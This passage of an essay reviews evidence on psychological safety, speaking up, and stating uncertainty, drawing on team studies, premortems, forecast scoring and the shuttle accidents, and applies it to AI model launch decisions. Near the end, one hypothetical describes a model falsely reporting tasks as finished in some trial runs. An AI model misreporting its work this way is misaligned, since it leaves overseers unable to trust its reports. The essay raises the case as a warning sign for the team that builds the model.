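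A meta-analysis reduces chance error but keeps any bias its studies share. If every study measures a true correlation of 0.3 as 0.4 because the same people rate both things, combining 136 samples gives a very precise estimate of 0.4. Newman, Donohue and Eva's *Psychological Safety* (2017), a review of 62 studies, found a shortage of research that follows teams over time. Such research would help tell causes from effects.

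The best-known corporate evidence comes from Project Aristotle, Google's internal study of what makes its teams effective. According to Google's public guide to the project, the researchers studied 180 engineering and sales teams. The guide ranks psychological safety first among five features of effective teams. The researchers had trouble defining "effective" because executives cared most about results, such as sales figures and product launches, while team members thought culture mattered most. They used four measures: ratings by executives, team leaders and members, and sales against quarterly targets.

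This was a sensible design, especially for the sales teams, whose revenue doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the culture. Engineering teams had no equivalent of a sales target. Google has published its conclusions but not the dataset or the full statistical results, so outsiders can't check how strongly safety predicted each of the four measures, or how far the ranking depended on which measure the researchers used. Project Aristotle adds some weight to the findings from other companies, but less than its fame would suggest. It also measured general effectiveness, which a team can have even when it ships a product that someone should have stopped.

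### Software teams

Software development resembles AI work more closely than nursing or furniture-making does. Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, mapped 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. In these studies, safer teams tend to have higher productivity, software quality, innovation and satisfaction, and better communication and decision-making. Recurring obstacles include poor communication, leadership problems, organisational structure and heavy workloads.

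The number 112 probably overstates how much research there is on psychological safety itself. The search also included papers that used broader terms such as "human factors" or "social factors", so some may concern teamwork in general. Researchers define and measure psychological safety in different ways, so their results are hard to combine.

Proposals for improving psychological safety include changes to leadership, communication, training and the use of agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles with frequent feedback. Manzoor and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether such practices work or whether any benefit lasts. Most of the advice that a manager at an AI company can find in this literature has therefore not been seriously tested.

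One of the more substantial studies of software quality is *The Role of Psychological Safety in Promoting Software Quality in Agile Teams* (2024), by Adam Alami, Mansooreh Zahedi and Oliver Krancher. They interviewed 20 practitioners, then surveyed 423, and concluded that people in safe teams admit mistakes, take the initiative on quality, and use what the team learns in later decisions. The mechanism is plausible, and combining interviews with a survey strengthens the study, but both methods rely on what people say they do about quality. Future studies could count defects, but if staff report the defects themselves, safer teams may report more of them, as in the hospital research.

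Tkalich and colleagues followed three teams at a Norwegian banking-software company through the pandemic and conducted 16 interviews. Developers described code review as a safety net because someone else looked at their work before it reached customers and no one person took the blame for a fault. They valued meetings after serious failures for a similar reason. The teams kept both practices when they moved to remote work.

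Speaking up fared less well. People found it harder to join a discussion by video, and when some colleagues were together in the office, those at home tended to listen passively. People found criticism harder to give in person than in writing, but they took it less badly. In an AI team that does its reviews in chat threads, a colleague may therefore read a short caveat as an attack. The company had already made psychological safety a strategic priority, so its experience may not be typical.

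### Does safety get in the way of honesty?

Dyer and colleagues report that safety and candour can conflict, whereas the studies so far treat safety as an aid to candour. Their four team cultures depend on separating the two. In BYU Marriott's *Key to Innovation is Fostering Intellectual Honesty* (2023), Dyer explains that candid discussion can make people feel less safe, and that an emphasis on cohesion and safety can discourage candid debate.

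According to a press release from MIT Sloan Management Review (2023), the researchers measured psychological safety with Edmondson's survey questions. They wrote their own questions for intellectual honesty, drawing on interviews with dozens of teams and on earlier research about employee voice.

The press release omits the number of people surveyed and the figure most relevant to the claim, the correlation between the two scores. If safety generally undermined honesty, teams that scored higher on one would tend to score lower on the other. Edmondson's study gives a reason to doubt that they do. Her scale for learning behaviour correlated 0.80 with psychological safety, and it included statements about speaking up to test assumptions and settling disagreements openly in the group, which come close to intellectual honesty. Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so 0.80 is probably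 too high, but a strong negative relationship between safety and honesty would be hard to reconcile with that result.

Finding teams of all four types doesn't show that safety and honesty conflict. Suppose that both qualities follow a bell curve, and that a researcher rates each team high or low on each quality by whether it is above the midpoint. The share of teams that are high on one and low on the other is then arccos(r) / π, where r is the correlation. With r = 0.8, about 20% of teams would be "anxious" or "comfortable" even though the two qualities were strongly correlated.

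Dyer and colleagues claim only that psychological safety and intellectual honesty "can sometimes work against each other", which is weaker than claiming a general trade-off. This is plausible, since friends do spare one another's feelings. But the report appeared in a magazine for managers, and one of its authors, Curtis Lefrandt, is chief executive of a consulting firm, Innovator's DNA, which may benefit if companies decide that psychological safety is not enough. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but it makes independent data more desirable. For now, the four cultures are more useful as descriptions than as an established result.

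### Can a team have too much safety?

In *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023), Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli argued that performance on routine tasks improves with psychological safety up to a point and then declines. A team that feels very safe may experiment or discuss when it should be doing the task, or may worry too little about doing it badly. The decline was weaker where members felt collectively accountable for results. *Slacking Off in Comfort* (2019), by Deng, Leung, Lam and Huang, similarly proposes that safety reduces the fear of failure but may also reduce effort.

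Such a curve is compatible with the positive correlations in other research. For example, if a team's performance were 12s − s², where s is its safety score, performance would be 32 at a score of 4, 36 at 6 and 35 at 7. If most teams scored around 5, a researcher who fitted a straight line would find that safety helps and miss the small decline above 6.

The worry about too much safety has good replies. Edmondson suggested in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and may not be worthwhile on repetitive work with clear criteria for success. In a 2015 meta-analysis, *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, Bret Sanner and Stuart Bunderson found that safety was more strongly linked to learning and performance where the work depended heavily on knowledge. The role of accountability also fits Edmondson's view that a team needs high standards as well as safety. On that view, the problem is low standards,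 and frightening people would be a poor way to raise them.

AI work includes both routine and non-routine tasks. Running a fixed set of tests in the prescribed order is routine, and a team that feels free to skip the dull ones could do harm. The evidence for a decline has little bearing on non-routine work, such as deciding whether three odd results mean anything. A company would need to be confident that its staff already report their doubts before worrying that they feel too safe, and few companies have measured whether they do.

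### What correlation and self-report cannot show

A correlation between safety and performance does not show which came first. People feel safer after they raise a problem and come to no harm, and a successful team has less to blame anyone for. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not trace how safety and performance affect each other over time, because she surveyed her teams only once.

A third factor, such as good management, may produce both safety and performance. If good management correlates 0.6 with each, they will correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other even if neither affects the other. In that case, a company that bought a course on psychological safety because of the correlation would not improve its teams' performance. Researchers can adjust for a manager's coaching if they have measured it, but Edmondson's three questions about coaching mostly asked whether the leader was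 available. Randomised trials deal with this problem better because they assign the change to teams at random.

Surveys are also least reliable in teams where people are most afraid to speak up. Suppose that in a ten-person team, six members would score 6 and four frightened members would score 2, giving a true average of 4.4. If three of the frightened members don't return the form because they doubt that it is anonymous, the average rises to 5.4. Such doubt is reasonable in a team of four, where the manager can guess who wrote what.

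The larger gap is that none of these studies measured overconfidence by recording how sure team members were of particular claims and then checking the claims. Asking people whether they feel able to admit doubt doesn't show whether they have as much doubt as they should. A team could score 7 on every one of Edmondson's statements and still be wrong about a third of the things it was 90% sure of.

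## Experiments on speaking up and on stating uncertainty

Randomised trials are better than surveys at showing whether a change makes teams safer, but few researchers have run them inside companies. Much of the evidence on how people state uncertainty comes from volunteers doing short tasks.

### A trial in 544 teams

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) tested whether managers at Sandoz, then the generic drugs division of Novartis, could make their teams psychologically safer by changing how they held one-to-one meetings. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025), gives a fuller account.

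In September 2021, the company's leadership emailed managers in two groups, stressing psychological safety and asking them to hold regular one-to-one meetings. Three reminders followed over about six weeks. Managers of 192 teams also received a one-page "needs" guide, with instructions to turn the conversation from daily work to what mattered to each person in the long term, for example by asking employees to bring their own topics. Managers of another 181 teams received a "tasks" guide, with instructions to find and remove obstacles to people's work, such as competing goals or poor technology. Managers of the 171 control teams heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

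The researchers used the company's regular staff surveys from before and after the experiment. Employees rated from 0 to 100 how safe they felt sharing feedback with colleagues and whether their team valued different perspectives. A separate survey asked whether they felt they could speak their minds in the company without negative consequences. The table shows how many points above or below the control group each group ended up. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

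| Psychological safety | Needs guide | Tasks guide |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the team, all teams | +1.7* | +0.8 |
| In the team, least safe third at the start | +4.9* | +1.0 |
| In the team, middle third | +0.6 | +2.9* |
| In the team, safest third | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| In the company as a whole | +0.1 | −1.2 |

The needs guide produced a small average gain of about 1.7 points, or 14% of a standard deviation, on a starting average of about 83. One person in a team of ten raising her answers by 17 points would have the same effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 3.2 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The trial also doesn't show that the needs guide works better overall than the tasks guide, because the difference between them is about as large as the statistical error on either estimate.

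The gain in the least safe teams is more impressive. Fernández Castro suggests that people who feel unsafe need to feel valued as individuals before a conversation about obstacles helps them. She calls these subgroup results exploratory, and dividing the teams into thirds produces six comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance. After a simple correction for six comparisons, the 4.9-point gain is still significant but the 2.9-point gain is not.

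Why the needs guide worked is less clear. Employees in both groups reported meeting their managers more often than control employees, although calendar data from 144 teams showed a clear increase only with the needs guide. Yet employees whose managers had that guide did not report discussing personal matters significantly more than the control group. Holding the meetings may have mattered more than what was discussed. Teams in the needs group also rated their managers more highly and felt more encouraged to try new ways of working. Fernández Castro describes a gain in willingness to take informed risks as significant too, but the estimate in her table (1.1 points, standard error 0.8) is not.

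Nobody counted the concerns that people raised. An evaluator at an AI company might feel safer giving a teammate feedback and still say nothing about a launch. Executives outside her team usually make launch decisions, so the company-wide score is more relevant there, and neither guide improved that score. However, the two surveys worded their questions differently, so the team and company results aren't fully comparable. Sending an email and a one-page guide takes little effort, so an AI company with several frightened teams could reasonably copy the needs guide with low expectations.

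Companies can also reward people for being forthcoming. Fernández Castro's thesis includes a trial of a similar reward, run with Hoa Ho and Maren Mickeler at a large Ugandan bank. In half of 78 branches, the bank publicly recognised the employees whom colleagues and supervisors had rated most helpful. Two months later, employees in those branches were 21% more likely than employees in the other branches to write down advice for struggling colleagues when the bank asked them to.

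The researchers also varied who would find out that an employee had contributed. When nobody would find out, the award made no difference (44% contributed, against 43% in the control branches). It raised contributions by 15% when colleagues would know and by 30% when top management would. An award for people who flag risks might therefore do little to increase reports through an anonymous form. The comparison is imperfect, because advice for a struggling colleague is more welcome than a doubt about next week's release.

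### Leaders who share criticism of themselves

A manager can ask her team for criticism, which leaves the team to take the risk, or she can take the risk herself by telling them what others have criticised her for. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) compared the two approaches, starting with chief executives. Each approach independently predicted how psychologically safe board members thought the top management team was. That result is a correlation, and the board members were judging other people's safety.

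They then randomly assigned leaders to share feedback they had received or to seek feedback from their teams. A year later, only sharing had improved teams' psychological safety. Interviews two years after the experiment suggested a reason. Leaders who shared criticism tended to commit publicly to keep doing so, and their staff reciprocated. Some leaders who had only asked for feedback became defensive or didn't act on it, and the early openness faded.

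If that explanation is right, asking for criticism and then ignoring it teaches people that speaking up is futile. But the interviews were done afterwards, and Coutifaris and Grant did not randomise whether leaders acted on the criticism they heard. That criticism was also about the leaders' own performance. The head of an AI laboratory could do something comparable by opening a launch meeting with the worst thing a reviewer said about her last launch. This could plausibly help an evaluator to mention a doubtful test result, but that extrapolates from how people talk about their boss to how they talk about a model.

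### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A team that wants objections can appoint a devil's advocate to make them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate helps as much as a person who really disagrees.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a claim for compensation. She learned that two other people agreed with her that the compensation should be low. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. When B argued for high compensation, some participants believed this was B's true opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same case either way, because the researchers had programmed all the arguments beforehand. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts.

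The devil's advocate mostly prompted thoughts that supported the participant's original view, while people who faced a real dissenter thought more about both sides. A further experiment varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's actual opinion, and measured the number and quality of their solutions. Real dissent again worked better than role-play.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. A real dissenter might change her mind or press a point further, and her colleagues have to wonder why she holds her view. Nemeth adds that even a mistaken dissenter frees others to disagree, because much of a majority's power comes from being unanimous.

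Some research is more favourable to appointed objectors. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which a group compares two plans built on opposing assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. This doesn't contradict Nemeth, since no group in the comparison relied on a real dissenter. A devil's advocate may be one of the better formal methods but still a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees.

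An evaluator who argues against a launch at an AI company has to keep working with her colleagues afterwards, unlike a participant in a laboratory experiment. Appointing her devil's advocate makes it safer for her to voice a doubt she already has, but colleagues may then discount it because arguing against the launch is her assigned role. In the earlier calculation, the role lowers both the personal harm from speaking (c) and the chance that speaking changes anything (r). If a team knows who has doubts, it would probably do better to ask that person to make her own case, and to protect her afterwards. Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, and a launch team could have more of both and still make the wrong decision.

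### Premortems and the 30% claim

A premortem gives everyone on a team the job of objecting to a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, including ones it would normally be impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason until the team has recorded them all. The manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

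The procedure should help with several causes of silence. Team members are asked to name weaknesses, so nobody looks disloyal for doing it, and they don't need solid data. They also write before they hear one another, which stops them from taking their colleagues' silence as agreement. Unlike a devil's advocate, a team member can give a reason she believes.

Klein's main example involved software for military planners. A man who had kept quiet through a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in use. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. An anecdote from the method's inventor is weak evidence, but it shows how a premortem can uncover both a problem and a solution that people have kept to themselves.

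People who recommend premortems often say that they improve the ability to identify the causes of failure by 30%. The figure comes from Klein, who wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%" and attributed this to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In *The premortem*, Collins checked the claim against their paper and found only that people gave about 30% more reasons when they treated an event as certain than when they treated it as possible. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

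So the study doesn't support the word "correctly". If a team lists 13 possible causes instead of 10, and the extra three are far-fetched, it has produced 30% more reasons but understands the risk no better. The 1989 research also didn't test the premortem, which Klein devised later.

Other studies that Collins summarises did test the premortem. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Doing a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. That is useful if the students were overconfident, but if a team correctly believes that a plan has an 80% chance of success, lowering its confidence to 60% makes its calibration worse. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem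 group, so a launch team may also finish the session overconfident.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) is closer to AI work. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding severe, hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

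This is better evidence for the premortem than the 30% figure, because the panel judged quality and knew what had gone wrong. However, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, roughly ten for each method. The engineers also had no deadline of their own and no shares tied to the torpedo's success. An AI launch team has a stake in the outcome, which may affect what its members are willing to write down.

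Evidence from the field is encouraging but hard to interpret. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 real premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site over almost eight years and concluded that the method was much better at bringing out risks. The review was not a controlled experiment, and it covered a practice that the site had already singled out as a success.

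Premortems may also steer people towards the wrong kind of cause. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a conference poster on a series of studies, reports that premortems reduce overconfidence but lead people to blame imagined failures on bad luck and other things outside their control. An AI team might list hostile journalists and reckless users but leave out the test it skipped. A leader could counter this by asking everyone to write at least one reason that begins with something the team did.

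### How listeners react to doubt

People who leave out their uncertainty often assume that admitting it would make their audience trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter examined this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 participants, they presented facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment used a live article on the BBC News website.

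Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the decline came from verbal statements, such as saying that a figure might be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust very little, and it also shows readers how large the error could be, which a vague verbal warning leaves them to guess.

Someone reporting on a model's abilities can often work out such a range. Suppose an evaluator's model has failed a dangerous task in all 40 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. She could therefore write that the model succeeded in none of 40 attempts, and that these results are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. This range accounts only for chance variation, so she would need to say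 separately that better prompting might have drawn out the ability.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons report 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice acknowledged uncertainty.

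An AI company could teach its staff in an afternoon to describe uncertainty about a problem without expressing doubt about themselves. Someone who says "I'm not really sure, but there may be a problem" sounds as if they are admitting incompetence. A speaker who says "The chance of a real fault is about 60%, and two more days of tests would tell us" can be just as uncertain about the fault, but she clearly knows her business.

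Neither set of experiments reproduces a launch meeting. Readers of a news article about unemployment have no release date to defend, and everyone accepts that the result of a match is uncertain. A head of product may believe that a model either is or isn't safe, and take an estimate of 60% as a sign that the evaluator hasn't done the work. Or she may trust the evaluator completely but plan around the most reassuring number in the range. The results do weaken the excuse that caveats destroy credibility, at least when the caveats are stated as numbers.

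### Competing to sound sure

Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore found a harsher result when advisers competed with each other. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) describes a game in which volunteers earned money by guessing people's weight from photographs. Before each guess, volunteers could buy advice from one of several advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's estimate.

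The more confident advisers sold more advice. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Over successive rounds, advisers claimed more and more certainty, beyond what their accuracy justified. The escalation disappeared when each buyer dealt with a single adviser and chose only whether to buy.

The findings can be reconciled with those of Gaertig and Simmons. Their participants saw the advice itself, including its ranges and probabilities, whereas buyers in Radzevick and Moore's market had little except confidence to judge it by. An executive who reads only the summary line of each team's report is in the same position as those buyers.

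The experiment also bears on the theory that confidence brings status, because it shows that competition for influence can make strangers overconfident within an hour. The market was artificially simplified, and people inside a company remember for longer who was wrong. However, the buyers learned the true weight after each round, whereas executives deciding on an AI launch may wait months to learn whether a safeguard held, and may never find out if nobody attacks it. Correction was too weak in the experiment and is probably weaker still in such a company. If several outside firms compete to evaluate the same developer's models, their reports could gradually express more certainty even if every evaluator is honest.

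### What people mean by "likely" and "possible"

People can agree on how to word a risk while disagreeing about how likely it is. The best-known example comes from Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a 1951 intelligence report that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a colleague asked what that meant, Kent said he had been thinking of odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked the analysts who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

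Kent's story is an anecdote, but David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found a similar problem under controlled conditions in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). The panel uses fixed terms, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Volunteers who read sentences from the reports interpreted the terms in widely varying ways, generally as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Letting them consult the official definitions didn't solve the problem, but putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence worked better.

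The harm a vague word does depends on the decision. If a company will delay a release when the chance of a serious fault is above 50%, an evaluator who believes it is 70% might write that a fault is "likely". A manager who takes "likely" to mean 75% will delay the release, but one who takes it to mean 45% won't, even if both read her report carefully. "Possible" is worse, since it applies to a risk of one in a million as well as to one in two. It also allows everyone who wrote it to claim, after a release goes badly, that they gave a warning.

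This research is among the closest to AI practice, because an AI company's staff also write technical findings for readers who did not do the tests. Kent's analysts had approved the text together before they discovered that they disagreed. Stating probabilities as numbers takes little effort in an internal report, and the same remedy applies to the probability statements in system cards. Some evaluators may object that a number would suggest false precision when they have little evidence. A wide range such as 20–60% answers that objection, and still shows a colleague who would have said 5% that there is something to discuss.

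### Scoring forecasts

Numbers also make it possible to check who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A person's score is the average over all her forecasts. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up both possible outcomes, so some publications give figures twice as large.)

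Suppose an analyst makes ten claims with 90% confidence and six turn out to be true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Lower scores are better. If she had said 60% each time, she would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Her overconfidence gave her a worse score than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time.

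More generally, if her claims are true with probability p and she states f, her expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on what she says, and it is smallest when f equals p, so stating her honest belief is always her best strategy. In the example, overclaiming by 0.3 raises her expected penalty by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.24 to 0.33.

An analyst's score also improves when she can tell riskier releases from safer ones. If one release in five runs into trouble, an analyst who gives every release a 20% chance of trouble has an expected score of 0.16. A second analyst might correctly give half the releases a 35% chance and the other half 5%. Both are well calibrated, but the second analyst's expected score is lower, and therefore better, at about 0.14.

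A company that scores forecasts needs a long record to detect overconfidence reliably. An analyst who claims 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time still has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right. The score is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a model has a 1% chance of causing one, an analyst who says the chance is zero scores only 0.01² = 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1%. For risks like this, a company would do better to score forecasts of more frequent events that precede a disaster, such as whether an outside tester will get past a safeguard within a month.

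Practice with scored forecasts seems to help. In a forecasting tournament on world politics funded by US intelligence, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in estimating probabilities. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over four years. The volunteers answered questions with clear deadlines, whereas an AI evaluator often has to forecast something for which nobody has defined what would count as being wrong.

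### Betting inside companies

An internal prediction market combines the forecasts of many employees. A contract might pay 1 unit if a product ships by June and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.70 implies about a 70% chance of shipping by then, and an employee who thinks 40% is more realistic can expect to profit by selling. She can express her doubt without arguing with anyone in a meeting, and her profit depends on her accuracy rather than on how sure she sounds.

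In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a large, unnamed materials company. At all three firms, the markets improved on the forecasts of the company's own experts, cutting the average squared error by as much as 25%, even though there were few traders, the rewards were small, and some employees might have wanted to influence the price.

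Traders in Google's markets put too high a price on outcomes that were good for the company. The bias tended to shrink over time, and experienced traders with good records bet against it. The study was observational, so it can't show what the companies would have forecast without the markets. It does show that people can be too optimistic about their employer even when they have money or prizes at stake and nothing to fear from stating a pessimistic view. Optimism in an AI company therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is hiding a concern.

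A prediction market on whether a model is safe to release is very different from one on deadlines or sales. Suppose an AI company opens a market on whether a model will cause a serious incident within six months of launch, and the price reaches 0.40. If the company cancels the launch because of the price, it has to return the bets, and nobody learns whether 0.40 was right. If the company goes ahead, some traders stand to profit from an incident, including people who could prevent one. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can trade, since few employees may know the test results.

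Prediction markets on narrower questions avoid much of this problem. An AI company could ask its staff whether a planned evaluation will finish on time, or whether an outside team will break a safeguard before the launch date. The company will learn both answers soon, whatever it decides about the launch. If the official schedule assumes that the tests will finish on time and the market price implies a 30% chance, the head of product has a reason to ask what the traders know.

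## Accident investigations and reporting systems in other industries

Investigators of major accidents can question everyone involved and collect their charts and emails, so they can publish a record of how a doubt passed from an engineer to the person who made the decision. Companies rarely publish such records. Two of the most detailed records concern NASA's space shuttles Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, and Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

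### Challenger: the engineers who objected

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some of the O-rings on earlier flights. The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. The engineers feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time.

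The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed a teleconference held the evening before the launch. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

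Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they concluded that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove this. Suppose one company releases a product only if it is 95% sure the product is safe, while another releases it unless someone is 95% sure it will fail. When the chance of failure is between 5% and 95%, the two companies will make opposite decisions on the same evidence. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 60% chance of a serious fault would stop the release only at the first company.

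The right threshold for delaying a launch depends on what is at stake. If losing a shuttle is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the delay would prevent the loss, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. Boisjoly needed to show only that the danger was above a threshold like this, not that the seals would fail.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had made his case and accepted that managers had the right to overrule him, much as Amazon's rule on open disagreement requires. Thiokol therefore seemed united to the NASA staff on the call. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay with Mulloy and Mulloy's boss. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level, and neither he nor his boss passed the objections on to the officials who would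 decide. As a result, four senior officials, including the launch director, did not know that Thiokol had ever objected.

Fear explains little of this, because the engineers spoke up and Hardy testified that nobody on the call was prevented from speaking. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, which supports the argument about power.

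### Columbia: what a slide left out

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have settled the question. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes this as another reversal of the burden of proof.

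The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that others had calibrated using pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was, by one estimate, 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. The engineers put both numbers at the bottom of a slide, under a title stating that the test data indicated "conservatism". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from barely detectable to fatal.

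The uncertainty could disappear without anyone lying. A manager who read only the title would have been reassured. The engineers could instead have opened with a plain sentence, such as "We have never tested this model on foam anywhere near this size, so we don't know how badly the wing is damaged." The full briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, but the managers in charge of the mission spent only three minutes on the subject.

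During the space shuttle Columbia's final mission, engineers shared their worries by email with colleagues but did not forward them to the mission's managers. People in the managers' meetings felt pressure not to speak about matters outside their own specialism. The safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, were largely silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority with its own budget, no responsibility for the schedule, and the sole right to grant exceptions to technical standards.

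The board also advised leaders to play devil's advocate when everyone agrees. Nemeth's experiments suggest that asking the NASA engineers who really disagreed to speak would have worked better.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), asked why experienced engineers had kept launching shuttles with damaged seals. Her answer was the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a departure from the design as normal. The Columbia board found the same sequence in both accidents:

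1. Engineers see damage that the design was supposed to rule out.
2. They analyse it, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate that much, and fly again with a temporary fix or none.
3. Their decision becomes a precedent. When the damage recurs, they treat it as expected behaviour instead of a warning.
4. Worse damage occurs without a disaster, and they widen the range they consider acceptable to include it.
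5. Managers give the problem a less serious official label, so it gets less time and money.

In 1986 the Presidential Commission described how NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the booster joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. NASA reached the same last step with foam in October 2002, when a large piece hit part of a booster. Managers had classed earlier cases of this kind as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status and kept flying.

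Each success made the next step easier to defend, but 24 successes in a row were weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of such a run would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. None of those flights had launched in weather as cold as Challenger's last one, so they were even weaker evidence that the seals would hold.

An AI team could go through the same steps. Suppose a model falsely reports a task as finished in 3 of 40 trial runs, and the team decides that this is tolerable. If the next version does it in 5 runs, the team may call the result "in line with earlier models", although nobody has found the cause. One safeguard is to write down the limit and the reason for it before testing the next version, so that the team can still move the limit but will do so knowingly.

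### The problem of hindsight

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The Columbia board acknowledged this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, had compared flying with the known faults to Russian roulette, but the board said that people at NASA had not seen the risk that way. They examined incidents one at a time, and many were followed by flights without trouble.

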